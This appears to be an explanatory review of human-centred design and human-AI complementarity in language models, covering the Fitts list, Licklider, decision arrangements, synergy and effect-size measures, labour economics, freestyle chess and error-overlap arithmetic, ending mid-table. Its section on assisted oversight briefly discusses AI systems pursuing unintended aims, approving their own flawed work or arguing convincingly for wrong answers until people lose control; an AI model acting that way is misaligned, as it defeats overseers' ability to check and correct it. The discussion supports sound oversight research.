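# Human-centred design and human-AI complementarity in language models, and the evidence on joint performance

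## Two design principles and how joint performance is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions. People use these models to draft reports, write software, study and weigh decisions. Often the person sets the task, the model produces something, and the person accepts, changes or discards it. The quality of the result depends on the person, the model and how well they work together.

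Two principles guide the design of models for shared work. Human-centred design means building a system around the needs, values and control of the people who use it or whom it affects, and involving them at every stage. Complementarity means that a model should supply what people lack and leave to people what they do better. The term also refers to the difference in strengths that makes this possible. Designers often hold both principles at once. Fischer's *AI and Humans instead of AI versus Humans* combines them in a single framework, which it contrasts with replacing people. The principles are compatible as general aims, but they can conflict when someone has to decide what to build, and they call for different measurements.

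### Human-centred design from problem to deployment

In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the first principle to every stage of a model's life cycle. They borrow four rules from general design practice: put real people and their experience at the centre, solve the core problem, treat everything as part of a connected system, and keep building and revising prototypes. They also make a stricter demand, that users and other affected people take part throughout the process. Developers commonly consider people at only one stage, often a late one, when they adjust an already capable model to human preferences.

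The survey also counts people other than users as stakeholders. Data workers label text and rank a model's answers, and far more people have their writing included in training data, often without knowing it. Developers build their own values into the system when they decide what counts as good text. Some people don't use the model but are affected by it, such as a patient whose doctor uses one to write clinical notes. The survey gives no formula for ranking these stakeholders' claims, but it advises looking for those who have little say in the design and those whom the system could harm most.

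Human-centred work begins with the choice of problem. Before building a health coaching system called GPTCoach, Jörke and colleagues interviewed health experts and prospective users. The experts said that a good coach avoids unsolicited advice and helps clients find their own goals and obstacles. The team therefore built the system around motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change, instead of having a model simply generate advice from exercise data. The interviews also shaped the evaluation, in which trained experts coded the transcripts and judged more than 93% of the system's conversational moves to be consistent with the method or neutral. Across the wider economy, companies often skip this step. In a survey of 1,500 US workers that Ziems and colleagues cite, the tasks that workers wanted to hand to AI differed substantially from those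 for which companies were deploying and funding it.

Builders are responsible for recording where their data came from, who produced it and under what conditions, for seeking consent, and for involving the communities whose language they collect. Current practice falls well short of this. Developers can discard as much as 90% of raw web text as low quality, and filters trained on sources such as Wikipedia tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Using volunteers does not by itself make the data representative. OpenAssistant Conversations, an open project, gathered material from more than 13,000 volunteers, of whom 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. A model trained on the judgements of such a group learns that group's idea of a good answer.

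Developers training a model have to decide whose preferences it should follow, and which of a single person's preferences. Ziems and colleagues describe a student who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that learns from behaviour will supply them, though hints would better serve the student's own aim of learning the subject. Where groups disagree, developers can have the model set out the range of reasonable views, adopt a particular community's view on request, or give answers in proportion to how common they are in a population. All of these approaches have drawbacks. For instance, a model that adapts closely to its user can reinforce whatever the user already believes.

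Evaluation then has to go beyond exam-style tests of the model alone. Ziems and colleagues want developers to measure how people experience a model and how it affects society, over periods long enough for the novelty to wear off. They also favour tests that score a person and a model working together, an experiment that both design principles lead to.

The survey's goals for deployment are that people can understand the model, steer it and use it safely. These goals can conflict, since a model that adapts easily to each user's wishes may also exceed its safety limits. In workplaces, builders should watch for lost skills and heavier workloads. Ranganathan and Ye, whom the survey cites, studied 200 employees at a US technology company and found that using language models expanded people's tasks and mental load and brought no net reduction in hours.

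Much of this is still a research agenda. Ziems and colleagues document in detail how current data and tests neglect people, but they have much less evidence that involving people at every stage produces better outcomes. They concede that participation takes a long time, depends on trust and does not settle disagreements within a community.

### Complementarity from Fitts to Licklider

The idea of dividing work by ability is older than language models. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) set out a research plan for American air traffic control. It contained eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, now known as the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list.

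Six of the statements describe what people do better. They can detect faint sights and sounds, perceive patterns, improvise, store large amounts of information for a long time and recall the relevant part, reason from particular cases to general rules, and exercise judgement. The other five describe what machines do better, which is to respond fast and with precise force, repeat routine tasks, hold information briefly and erase it completely, calculate and deduce, and do many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and give the rest to the operator.

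The 1951 report included the caveat that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Language models have borne this out in two abilities it listed as human strengths: recalling relevant facts from a very large store and recognising patterns.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to work together more closely than they would by just dividing up tasks. In 1957 he had kept a record of his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but he saw from it where a computer could help. In his scheme, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the rare situations that no programmer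 had foreseen. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the clerical work between decisions.

Licklider wrote of a "dissimilarity (and therefore potential supplementation)" between people and computers. The principle is that partners gain from their differences, so two with the same strengths and blind spots have little to offer each other. Later economic and safety arguments for complementarity start from the same idea.

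He expected the arrangement to be temporary. He thought machines would probably come to outdo the brain at most of its functions, after an interim that might last 10 years or 500. A division of work based on complementarity is therefore sound only while the difference in strengths behind it persists, and builders have to redraw it as models improve.

De Winter and Dodou describe a deeper objection to the Fitts list, made by critics from Jordan in 1963 onwards, who accepted its facts but rejected its method. These critics argued that comparing people and machines item by item describes people as if they were a kind of machine, when what matters is how the two work together. Dekker and Woods added that handing a task to a computer removes a human weakness but also creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who remain. For example, once a machine does the work, someone has to monitor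 it, and the 1951 report already contained the view that people are extremely poor at this.

De Winter and Dodou still defend the list, arguing that it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, which is that machines take over a function when they surpass people at it. That seems a fair account of why organisations automate. The list is a weaker guide to how well a person and a machine will perform together, because it doesn't cover how either uses the other's output.

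### How a system can satisfy one principle and fail the other

Human-centred design determines whose interests a system serves and who controls it, while complementarity determines how to divide the work. Both ideas appear in the 1951 report. In the foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee responsible for the report, endorsed the principle that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines". That principle doesn't establish whether the controller or the computer should calculate a flight path, and allocating every task by ability can still leave the controller with a miserable job.

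The health coach shows that a human-centred system can fail to deliver a joint gain. After GPTCoach, Jörke and colleagues built Bloom, a mobile app that combined the coach with more conventional tools for changing habits. In a four-week randomised trial with 54 people, they compared Bloom with a version that had no language model. People with the language model spent about five times as long in the app. They also reported enjoying exercise more, believing more strongly in its benefits and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. But average physical activity was comparable in the two groups.

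By human-centred standards, Bloom did well. Users and experts shaped it, it left people in charge of their own plans, and they valued it. Ziems and colleagues treat the changes in belief as the most consequential result. But if the task is to get people to move more, the trial detected no benefit from adding the model. The trial was small and short, so it could easily have missed a modest gain, and a change of attitude may take more than four weeks to alter behaviour. It also could not include a condition in which the AI worked alone, because a model cannot exercise for someone.

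An invented example illustrates the opposite failure, drawing on a point about measurement in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026). Suppose a clinician and an AI system classify skin lesions with fewer errors together than either would make alone, but only because the clinician scrutinises every output all day. Suppose also that patients can no longer tell who is responsible for a diagnosis. The gain in accuracy comes at the expense of the clinician and the patients. The error rate does not show this because it leaves out effort, accountability and trust. It may also conceal a group of patients for whom the pair does worse.

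An efficient division of work by ability can also leave people with scattered, dull tasks, if those are the ones they still do better than machines. Licklider described large military and information systems in which the operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these "humanly extended machines" and denied that they were partnerships. Fischer likewise warns of people serving as stopgaps for the parts of a task that machines cannot yet do.

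### Who holds the decision

Designers often offer "a human in the loop" as the way to keep a system human-centred. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, point out that the phrase covers two different arrangements. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI makes the decision and people supply labels, corrections or advice, while in an AI-in-the-loop system, a person makes the decision with the AI's support.

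A video recommender is an example of the human-in-the-loop arrangement. A person may flag an unsuitable video, and the software takes the correction into account, but it still chooses what to show next. Natarajan and colleagues illustrate the other arrangement with a physician who prescribes oral steroids for pain from a knee injury. The AI system points out that the patient has diabetes and suggests reconsidering. The physician may reply that relieving the acute pain comes first, or may realise that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription. The physician could treat patients without the AI system, whereas the recommender depends on its AI to make any recommendations.

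Builders face different risks depending on who decides. When the AI decides, a careless or malicious adviser can mislead it, so the system needs a way to judge the credibility of its human sources. When the person decides, much depends on how they interpret the AI's output, including any tendency to trust what confirms their existing opinion. The tests differ too. Accuracy is an informative measure of a recommender, but for the physician's AI assistant, Natarajan and colleagues want evidence about the effect on the whole process, such as patients' health. They also consider it essential to remove components one at a time to see what each contributes.

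One arrangement often contains the other. For example, checking for drug interactions is part of general diagnosis, but only the checking is well defined enough to automate under human supervision. Natarajan and colleagues think that today's large general-purpose models lend themselves more readily to human-in-the-loop use, with the AI as the main actor. But the same language model can serve in either role. It can complete a piece of work and submit it for approval, or give a second opinion to someone who has already formed a view.

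Giving a person the final say keeps them in control, but it does not guarantee a better result, because they can reject good advice as well as bad. Whether the person and the AI perform better together has to be measured.

### Three comparisons, and Hedges' g

A full test needs three scores on the same task: the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. Ferrario and colleagues state the strictest standard in terms of error. If L stands for the error over a set of cases, the pair meets the standard when

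L(both) < min{L(person), L(AI)}

The person and the AI together must make less error than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues call this result complementarity, while Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it human-AI synergy. The separate name is useful because builders can follow the principle of complementarity and still fail to get synergy. Researchers have had difficulty producing synergy in experiments. Augmentation is a weaker standard, which requires only that the person and the AI together outperform the person alone, even if the AI does better alone.

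Suppose an insurer asks its staff to pick out fraudulent claims, with these invented scores:

| Condition | Claims judged correctly | Both together, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 10 points better: augmentation |
| AI alone | 85% | 5 points worse: no synergy |
| Both together | 80% | |

The staff did ten points better with the AI's help than without it, but five points worse than the AI would have done alone. One possible explanation is that they followed its advice often enough to gain from it but overruled it too often when it was right. An experimenter who didn't test the AI alone would report only the improvement.

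The relevant comparison depends on which options the insurer has. If the law requires a person to decide each claim, the insurer is choosing between staff with the AI and staff without it, so augmentation is the relevant result. If the insurer is free to automate, the 85% also matters, and the insurer needs a reason other than average accuracy to keep staff involved.

Percentages serve well enough within one experiment. Other experiments measure minutes, prices or ratings of quality, and to compare them researchers need a common unit. Hedges' g provides one by dividing the difference between two groups' average results by their typical spread:

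g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, which measures how widely results scatter around their group's average. J corrects a slight overestimate in small samples. It is approximately 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of results in the two groups.

Suppose the insurer tested 50 people without the AI and another 50 with it, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 points. The uncorrected difference is 10/8, or 1.25. With N = 100, J is about 0.992, so g for augmentation is 1.24. Synergy compares the pair with the AI, the better of the two working alone. If the AI's accuracy over 50 similar batches of claims varied by the same 8 points, g would be −0.62. A positive value means the pair did better than the stronger party alone, and a negative value means it did worse. By a common convention, 0.2 is a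 small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

A weakness of g is that an experiment on very similar participants can produce a larger value than one on a mixed group, even when the AI helped both by the same amount. If the spread had been 16 points instead of 8, the same ten-point improvement would have given a g of only 0.62.

Ferrario and colleagues list several limits of synergy as a standard. It is relative, so an unskilled person and a poor model can achieve it by doing better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is still poor. As a yes-or-no result, it doesn't distinguish a trivial gain from a large one or account for the time and effort the gain took. Measuring it requires the right answers, which become known only after the decision, if at all, so a clinician cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI on the current patient. Past results can also go out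 of date, because the developer may update the model and users may change how they work.

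## Arguments for building models around human strengths

People defend complementarity on three grounds. Economists argue that it keeps people's work valuable. Researchers who study joint decisions argue that partners who make different mistakes can correct each other. AI safety researchers argue that people can no longer supervise some systems without help. Each argument relies on a different premise that could be false, and better models make some of these premises more likely to hold and others less.

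### Bargaining power

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the best-known version of the economic argument. When a machine replicates what workers already do, an employer can use it in their place, and they lose bargaining power. When a machine lets people do things they could not do before, the employer still needs them, and they can insist on a share of the gains. Concentrated wealth also tends to bring concentrated political power. The trap is a state in which people without power cannot improve their position. Its name refers to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's.

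Part of the argument concerns who owns knowledge. For most of history, the knowledge needed to run a business was in many people's heads, so no one could buy it outright. That gave those people influence as well as an income. Once software contains the knowledge, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it.

One objection is that a rich, automated society could tax the owners and share the proceeds. Brynjolfsson agrees but argues that the recipients would have little leverage if the owners later changed the terms. He cites the precedent of free trade, where economists proposed compensating the people who lost out, but the winners largely reneged.

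Brynjolfsson also argues that complements create more wealth than substitutes do. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free goods such as pots, but their health and living standards would have been far below today's, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This premise is less convincing today than the one about bargaining, because it assumes that automation is confined to existing tasks, whereas an AI system that can do research may also invent new goods.

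Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise commands a high wage only when it is necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because few people can do the controllers' job. By this definition, only one of the five types of technology they distinguish is unambiguously good for workers.

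| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Uncertain, because higher output can lower prices |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Takes over tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Pulse oximeter, which replaces a laboratory blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for the experts |
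| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians must learn to install | Rises |

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the test to three hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance. The first guides an untrained person through each repair. The second analyses a trained mechanic's photographs and readings and suggests what to check, which helps the mechanic but also lets novices compete for harder jobs. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, work that almost nobody does yet, so it creates opportunities without devaluing anyone's skill.

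The tool for untrained people also shows that joint performance is a poor guide to wages. A novice would do far better with the tool than without it, which is augmentation. The two together would also outperform either alone, which is synergy, because the software cannot do the physical work. Yet mechanics' pay would fall, because almost anyone could do the job.

The economist Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, sees a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI. Expanding what workers can do makes their abilities less scarce, and scarcity makes expertise valuable. Education also spreads expertise, yet people don't consider universal literacy bad for workers. Gans adds that economists cannot reliably predict which type a new tool will be, and that they should identify a market failure before asking governments to favour one type.

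Acemoglu and colleagues concede that most real tools mix the types, and that ride-hailing apps held down drivers' earnings while opening the job to many more people. However, they propose a market failure. When workers earn more than they could elsewhere, a company may automate their tasks even if total output falls, because its owners keep a larger share of what remains. This is plausible, but they have no authoritative estimate of how much it skews investment in AI. Usage data are mixed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in January 2026 that people were learning, revising work or getting feedback in just over half of conversations on its website. Automated use dominated among businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

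The economic argument supports complementarity as a way of distributing gains, but it does not show that people and models will perform well together. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a replacement must be nearly flawless, while a stethoscope helps a doctor without being perfect. But a language model, unlike a stethoscope, offers a diagnosis. Because a doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis may do worse than with no help, a fallible model is useful only to someone who can often tell when it is wrong.

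### Different minds, different mistakes

The epistemic argument starts from earlier research, cited by Ferrario and colleagues, which found that people and AI models often make different kinds of errors. Each can then catch some of the other's. Such differences are likely because intelligence has many dimensions. Brynjolfsson points out, for example, that a 1970s pocket calculator outdoes any person at multiplication. The possible gain from combining them depends on how often people and models are wrong about the same cases.

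Language models may share some of people's mistakes because they learn from human writing and may absorb common misconceptions along with the facts. Shared mistakes reduce the possible gain from combining the two, but don't eliminate it if other mistakes differ. A harder problem is recognising which partner is right. Ferrario and colleagues describe an imaginary mathematics student, Jack, whose free chatbot skips assumptions and invents steps. Jack makes it show its intermediate work, tries extreme cases and compares the results with a textbook. He catches many of its errors, and its answers sometimes reveal his own. A student who copied the chatbot's answers would not benefit from the fact that they make different mistakes.

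The argument also does not hold when one partner makes no errors. If that partner is the AI, nobody can improve on it, and deferring to it may be entirely reasonable. Ferrario and colleagues use this case to show that a process can be reliable without synergy. The case adds to their criticism that synergy is scored after the fact and ignores costs and other aims.

Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past synergy as one piece of evidence about whether a way of working is reliable. They draw on computational reliabilism, a philosophical account which holds that people may accept a computer's output if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. They apply this to the whole process, including the person, the AI and the rules for how they interact. For example, a patient who cannot know whether a diagnosis is correct can still ask whether the clinic's procedure deserves confidence.

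Synergy counts towards that judgement, as do the error rates for different groups of patients. The clinic should also show that its procedure meets medical standards, for example that it has been tested under the conditions in which doctors use it. It also needs institutional safeguards, such as training, monitoring, a record of software updates and a person accountable for mistakes.

To account for cost, Ferrario and colleagues first measure the gain over the better partner, then subtract the price of obtaining it:

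gain = min{L(person), L(AI)} − L(both)

net gain = gain − λc

L is error, as before, and c is the extra resources needed to work together, such as minutes of staff time. The institution chooses λ, the smallest reduction in error it will accept for each unit of c. Suppose a doctor errs in 10% of cases, an AI in 8% and the two together in 6%, a gain of 2 percentage points over the AI alone. If the clinic requires a gain of 0.3 points for each extra minute per case, four minutes of joint review leave a net gain of 0.8 points, while ten minutes leave a net loss of 1 point.

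Ferrario and colleagues illustrate such a loss with a forensic laboratory that compares voices in recordings. The examiner and the software usually agree, and each further round of comparison takes scarce expert time and has to withstand questioning in court. Pursuing small improvements in accuracy would delay investigations and hearings, so the laboratory doesn't do it. For similar reasons, Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement.

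The repair is persuasive on costs, but it leaves the hardest judgement to whoever sets λ. Hospital managers and patients may value an avoided error very differently, so human-centred design would involve both in setting it. The repair answers the patient's problem less well, because past results still go out of date. Ferrario and colleagues call for monitoring and renewed validation after updates, but if a developer replaces its models every few months, a clinic may spend much of its time with little evidence about the current one.

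### Help with checking

Human review has become a constraint on progress at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The oversight argument generalises from situations like this. It holds that people should be able to judge the work of systems with serious consequences, but that they lack the time or knowledge to do so alone as the work becomes longer and harder. Builders should therefore make models good at what human reviewers find hard, such as finding a hidden error in thousands of lines of code.

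People have reason to keep judging models' work even once models judge it better, because a model's skill does not guarantee that it pursues the aims its developers intended. The Decoder's *anthropic says claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports the company's concern that, in systems that improve themselves, rare cases of unintended behaviour could become more frequent and less well understood until people lost control. If a system's aims are in doubt, its approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is sound.

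A model that assists the reviewer may miss the same errors as the model under review, or give a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Developers can reduce these risks by using a separately trained model and having it produce something the reviewer can verify, such as a test that the faulty program fails. Only experiments can show how well this works.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people should move from producing work to specifying, verifying and overseeing it. But people are poor monitors, and they may lose the expertise they need if they stop practising. The paper discusses a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study followed only nineteen doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed, so it is far from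 proof that using AI weakened the doctors' skills. Reviews of classroom research, by contrast, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

Unlike the other two arguments, the case for assisted oversight becomes stronger as models improve, because people can check less of the models' work without help. It implies only that people should be able to examine the work, not that they should keep doing part of it themselves.

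### When workers' wishes conflict with the division of work

Human-centred design and complementarity conflict most directly when a worker wants to keep a task that the model does better, or to hand over one that the worker does better. The survey of 1,500 US workers that Ziems and colleagues cite, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), helps to show where this happens. It covered 844 tasks done on computers in 104 occupations. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them if it could do so completely, and 52 AI experts rated how far current systems could automate it.

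On average, workers favoured automation for 46.1% of tasks, even after considering job security and how much they enjoyed the work. In 69% of favourable responses, workers cited freeing up time for more valuable work. Shao and colleagues put tasks that experts considered automatable but workers did not want to give up in a "red light" zone. They classed tasks that workers wanted to hand over but AI could not yet do well as research opportunities.

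Whether a red-light task should be automated depends partly on why the worker objects. In spoken interviews, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs, and about 16% missed human qualities, including creative control. Good test results could reduce distrust of its accuracy or reliability, but they would not give an illustrator a reason to hand over the work that makes the job worthwhile.

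The decision also depends on who a worse result would harm. If an illustrator keeps a task and the client is content with slower work, nobody else has much reason to object. A radiologist who insists on reading scans that a model reads more accurately puts patients at risk. Human-centred design does not automatically favour the radiologist, because patients' needs count too. The economic argument for complementarity may support a worker's wish to keep valuable expertise even when the model is more accurate.

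People sometimes want to hand over a task they do better than a model. This conflict is often easier to resolve than when they want to keep a task the model does better. Suppose a teacher writes better progress reports than a model but wants to hand them over to spend more time with pupils. Assigning each task to whoever does it better would leave the teacher with the reports, which would be a mistake if the extra time with pupils is worth more than the difference in quality. If parents relied on details that only the teacher would include, the teacher could supply those and let the model draft the rest.

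Many workers prefer to share tasks with AI. Shao and colleagues used a five-level scale of human involvement whose middle level is an equal partnership that outperforms either side alone. This level was the most common preference in 45.2% of occupations, but preferring such synergy is no evidence that workers would achieve it. The question also covered how much collaboration a task would need, so the answers mix workers' preferences with their predictions.

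Investment follows neither principle closely. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks they address, and 41% of the matches fell in zones where workers had little desire for automation. The survey ended in May 2025, and the experts' ratings of what AI can do have probably become outdated faster than the workers' preferences. As models become able to do more of the tasks that workers want to keep, those tasks move into the red-light zone, so conflict over them should become more common.

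### Freestyle chess

One objection to complementarity is that human strengths may not last, as Licklider already expected. Chess is the standard example, and Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer* recounts its history. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But people remained useful in freestyle chess, which lets players consult several computers and programs as they play. Two American amateurs won the first freestyle tournament in 2005, and for a time combinations of people and computers were the strongest players in the world. Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee saw these combinations as a model for work in general.

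The best human partners for chess software were typically about as good as a strong club player. Their useful skill was knowing when to leave the software alone, and they overruled it only a handful of times in a game. Some grandmasters failed badly because they trusted their own judgement and interfered too often.

Then the software improved. Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882 in 2014, the highest any person had achieved, while the best programs came to be rated around 3300. Chess's Elo system predicts that a program with that advantage would take about 92% of the points. Behavioral Scientist judged that the best freestyle teams' lead over the best software was disappearing, if not already gone. The economist Tyler Cowen describes a progression in which a machine at first adds little, then benefits from human help, later needs only occasional guidance, and finally does best when left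 alone.

Chess shows that synergy between humans and AI can be real but temporary. It is also an unusually favourable case for the objection that such synergy will not last, because the rules are fixed, both players can see the whole position, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A human partner can therefore contribute only skill at choosing moves or choosing between programs.

### Uneven progress outside chess

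Other kinds of work have not all moved steadily from needing human help to needing none. Margondai and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", where models surpass experts at some tasks and remain weak at others that look no harder. When researchers introduced a test of graduate-level science questions in late 2023, subject experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%, but models passed the experts within about a year. On a set of research-engineering tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

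That last comparison comes from a 2025 index, and models have since become much better at long tasks. METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Margondai and colleagues themselves note that the remaining human advantages have been shrinking, so a list of them is a poor basis for a product that will take years to build.

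AI is also improving at research judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength. The Next Web describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the company estimated Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. A division of research work between people and AI that made sense in February could have been out of date by August.

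Human expertise still improved results during part of this period. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. This pattern could reflect either a lasting human advantage in planning or a late stage in Cowen's progression, and the data, which end in April, cannot show which.

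### What can outlast superior skill

People can still be useful when a model is better than they are at every task. Economists distinguish absolute advantage, which means doing a task better, from comparative advantage, which means giving up less of other work to do it. Suppose that in an hour a model can draft 30 reports or check 12, while a person can draft 2 or check 4, with equal quality. The model is faster at both tasks, but in the time it takes to check one report, it could draft two and a half. The person could draft only half a report in the time they take to check one, so they have the comparative advantage in checking.

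If the person moves an hour from drafting to checking, the firm gains four checks and loses two drafts. The model can then do four fewer checks, which frees 20 minutes for ten more drafts. The firm ends up with the same number of checks and eight more drafts.

The argument from comparative advantage works only while the model's time is scarce. If the firm can cheaply buy another 20 minutes of it, the firm has little reason to pay the person more than those minutes cost. Comparative advantage can therefore preserve a job without preserving its wage, which was the economic argument's main concern. It also doesn't produce synergy in a single decision. When a model is more accurate than a person in every kind of case, a person who overrules it will usually make the result worse, even if it makes sense to employ that person elsewhere.

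People can improve on a model's output without being more skilled than the model if they have information it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg can correct the forecast. This advantage disappears when somebody enters the fact into the system or connects the model to hospital records. People also tend to override forecasts too often, because of facts that matter much less than a broken leg.

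The argument from values is more durable. A model might predict accurately whether a patient would accept a greater risk of death in exchange for fewer side effects. The patient can still change their mind, and the choice is theirs because they will bear the consequences. Better prediction can inform that choice, but it does not give the model the right to make it. Many decisions at work also depend partly on values, including what a research project is for and which mistakes a hospital most wants to avoid.

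Accountability is durable for a different reason. Laws and institutions create it, so a court may require a forensic examiner to explain and defend a voice comparison even if software makes fewer errors, and the requirement remains until someone changes the rules. The requirement doesn't improve the comparison by itself. An examiner who signs whatever the software produces can be blamed for a mistake but can't prevent it, so a rule that keeps a person responsible also has to give that person the time, information and help to disagree.

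## How differing mistakes make a joint gain possible

The epistemic argument for complementarity relies on people and AI models making different mistakes. To work out how much a pair could gain from those differences, an experimenter has to compare their answers case by case, not just their accuracy scores, and count how often both are right, only the person is right, only the AI is right, and both are wrong.

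### The four outcomes

Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 100 questions. The AI gets 70 right and the person gets 65 right, including 50 that both get right.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Replacing the AI's answer with the person's would fix an error on each of the 15 questions that only the person gets right (the opportunity), but introduce one on each of the 20 that only the AI gets right (the risk). Both terms come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026).

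An oracle is an imagined selector that picks the right answer whenever either partner has it. It fails only on the 15 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 85. In general,

oracle = AI's accuracy + opportunity = person's accuracy + risk

The oracle therefore beats the AI by the opportunity and the person by the risk. Its lead over the better partner is the smaller of these two amounts:

gain over the better partner = min(opportunity, risk)

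Here that is 15 points. A real pair has to find the right answer without an oracle. Exactly one partner is right on 35 of the questions. If the pair flips a coin whenever the partners disagree, it gets half of those right on average and scores 67.5, which is below the AI's 70. The average score from coin flips is always halfway between the two partners' scores, so it can never beat the better one. To score above 70, the pair must pick the right partner in more than 20 of the 35 cases (57%).

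Now suppose that the individual scores are the same but both are right on 62 questions. The AI alone is then right on only 8 questions and the person alone on 3, while both are wrong on 27. The pair's highest possible score falls to 73, and to beat the AI, the pair must choose correctly in more than 8 (73%) of the 11 cases where only one of them is right. Shared mistakes reduce the possible gain and make any gain harder to achieve.

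If the two partners' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 35% × 30%, or 10.5%, of the questions, and the ceiling would be 89.5%. Each percentage point of overlap above 10.5% lowers the ceiling by one point. The overlap is 4.5 points above that level in the first example and 16.5 points above it in the second.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse pairs without assuming anything about how either partner reaches an answer. If a pair keeps every answer on which both partners agree, it beats the AI only when the person corrects more AI errors than they discard correct AI answers. In the first example, a person who corrects 9 of the 15 can discard at most 8 of the 20 if the pair is to beat the AI. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage can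 discourage people from making the corrections that synergy requires.

Combining judgements can also raise accuracy while missing more of the patients who are ill. Suppose a clinic reports a disease only if the doctor and the AI both do. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and each partner independently judges 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy correctly, this rule raises accuracy from 80% to 94.4% because it removes most false alarms. But it finds only 32 of the ill patients, while either partner alone would find 40. Calling everyone healthy would be 95% accurate and find none of them. A clinic therefore needs to count correct and incorrect judgements separately for ill and healthy patients.

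### Kinds of case that suit each partner

A pair can choose between its two answers better than a coin flip would if it knows which kinds of case each partner handles well. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) sorts cases into types and gives the person a weight, w, between 0 and 1 for each type. The joint error on that type is then w times the person's error plus (1 − w) times the AI's.

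They prove that under these assumptions a combination cannot beat both partners if one partner is at least as good on every type of case, if each partner's error is the same on every type, or if the person's weight never changes. With a fixed weight, the joint error is an average of the two overall errors, so it cannot be lower than both.

In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and the doctors rely mostly on the algorithm for type 1 and mostly on their own judgement for type 2.

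| Errors, in grades | Doctor | Algorithm | Weight on doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller contrast, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Smaller contrast, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
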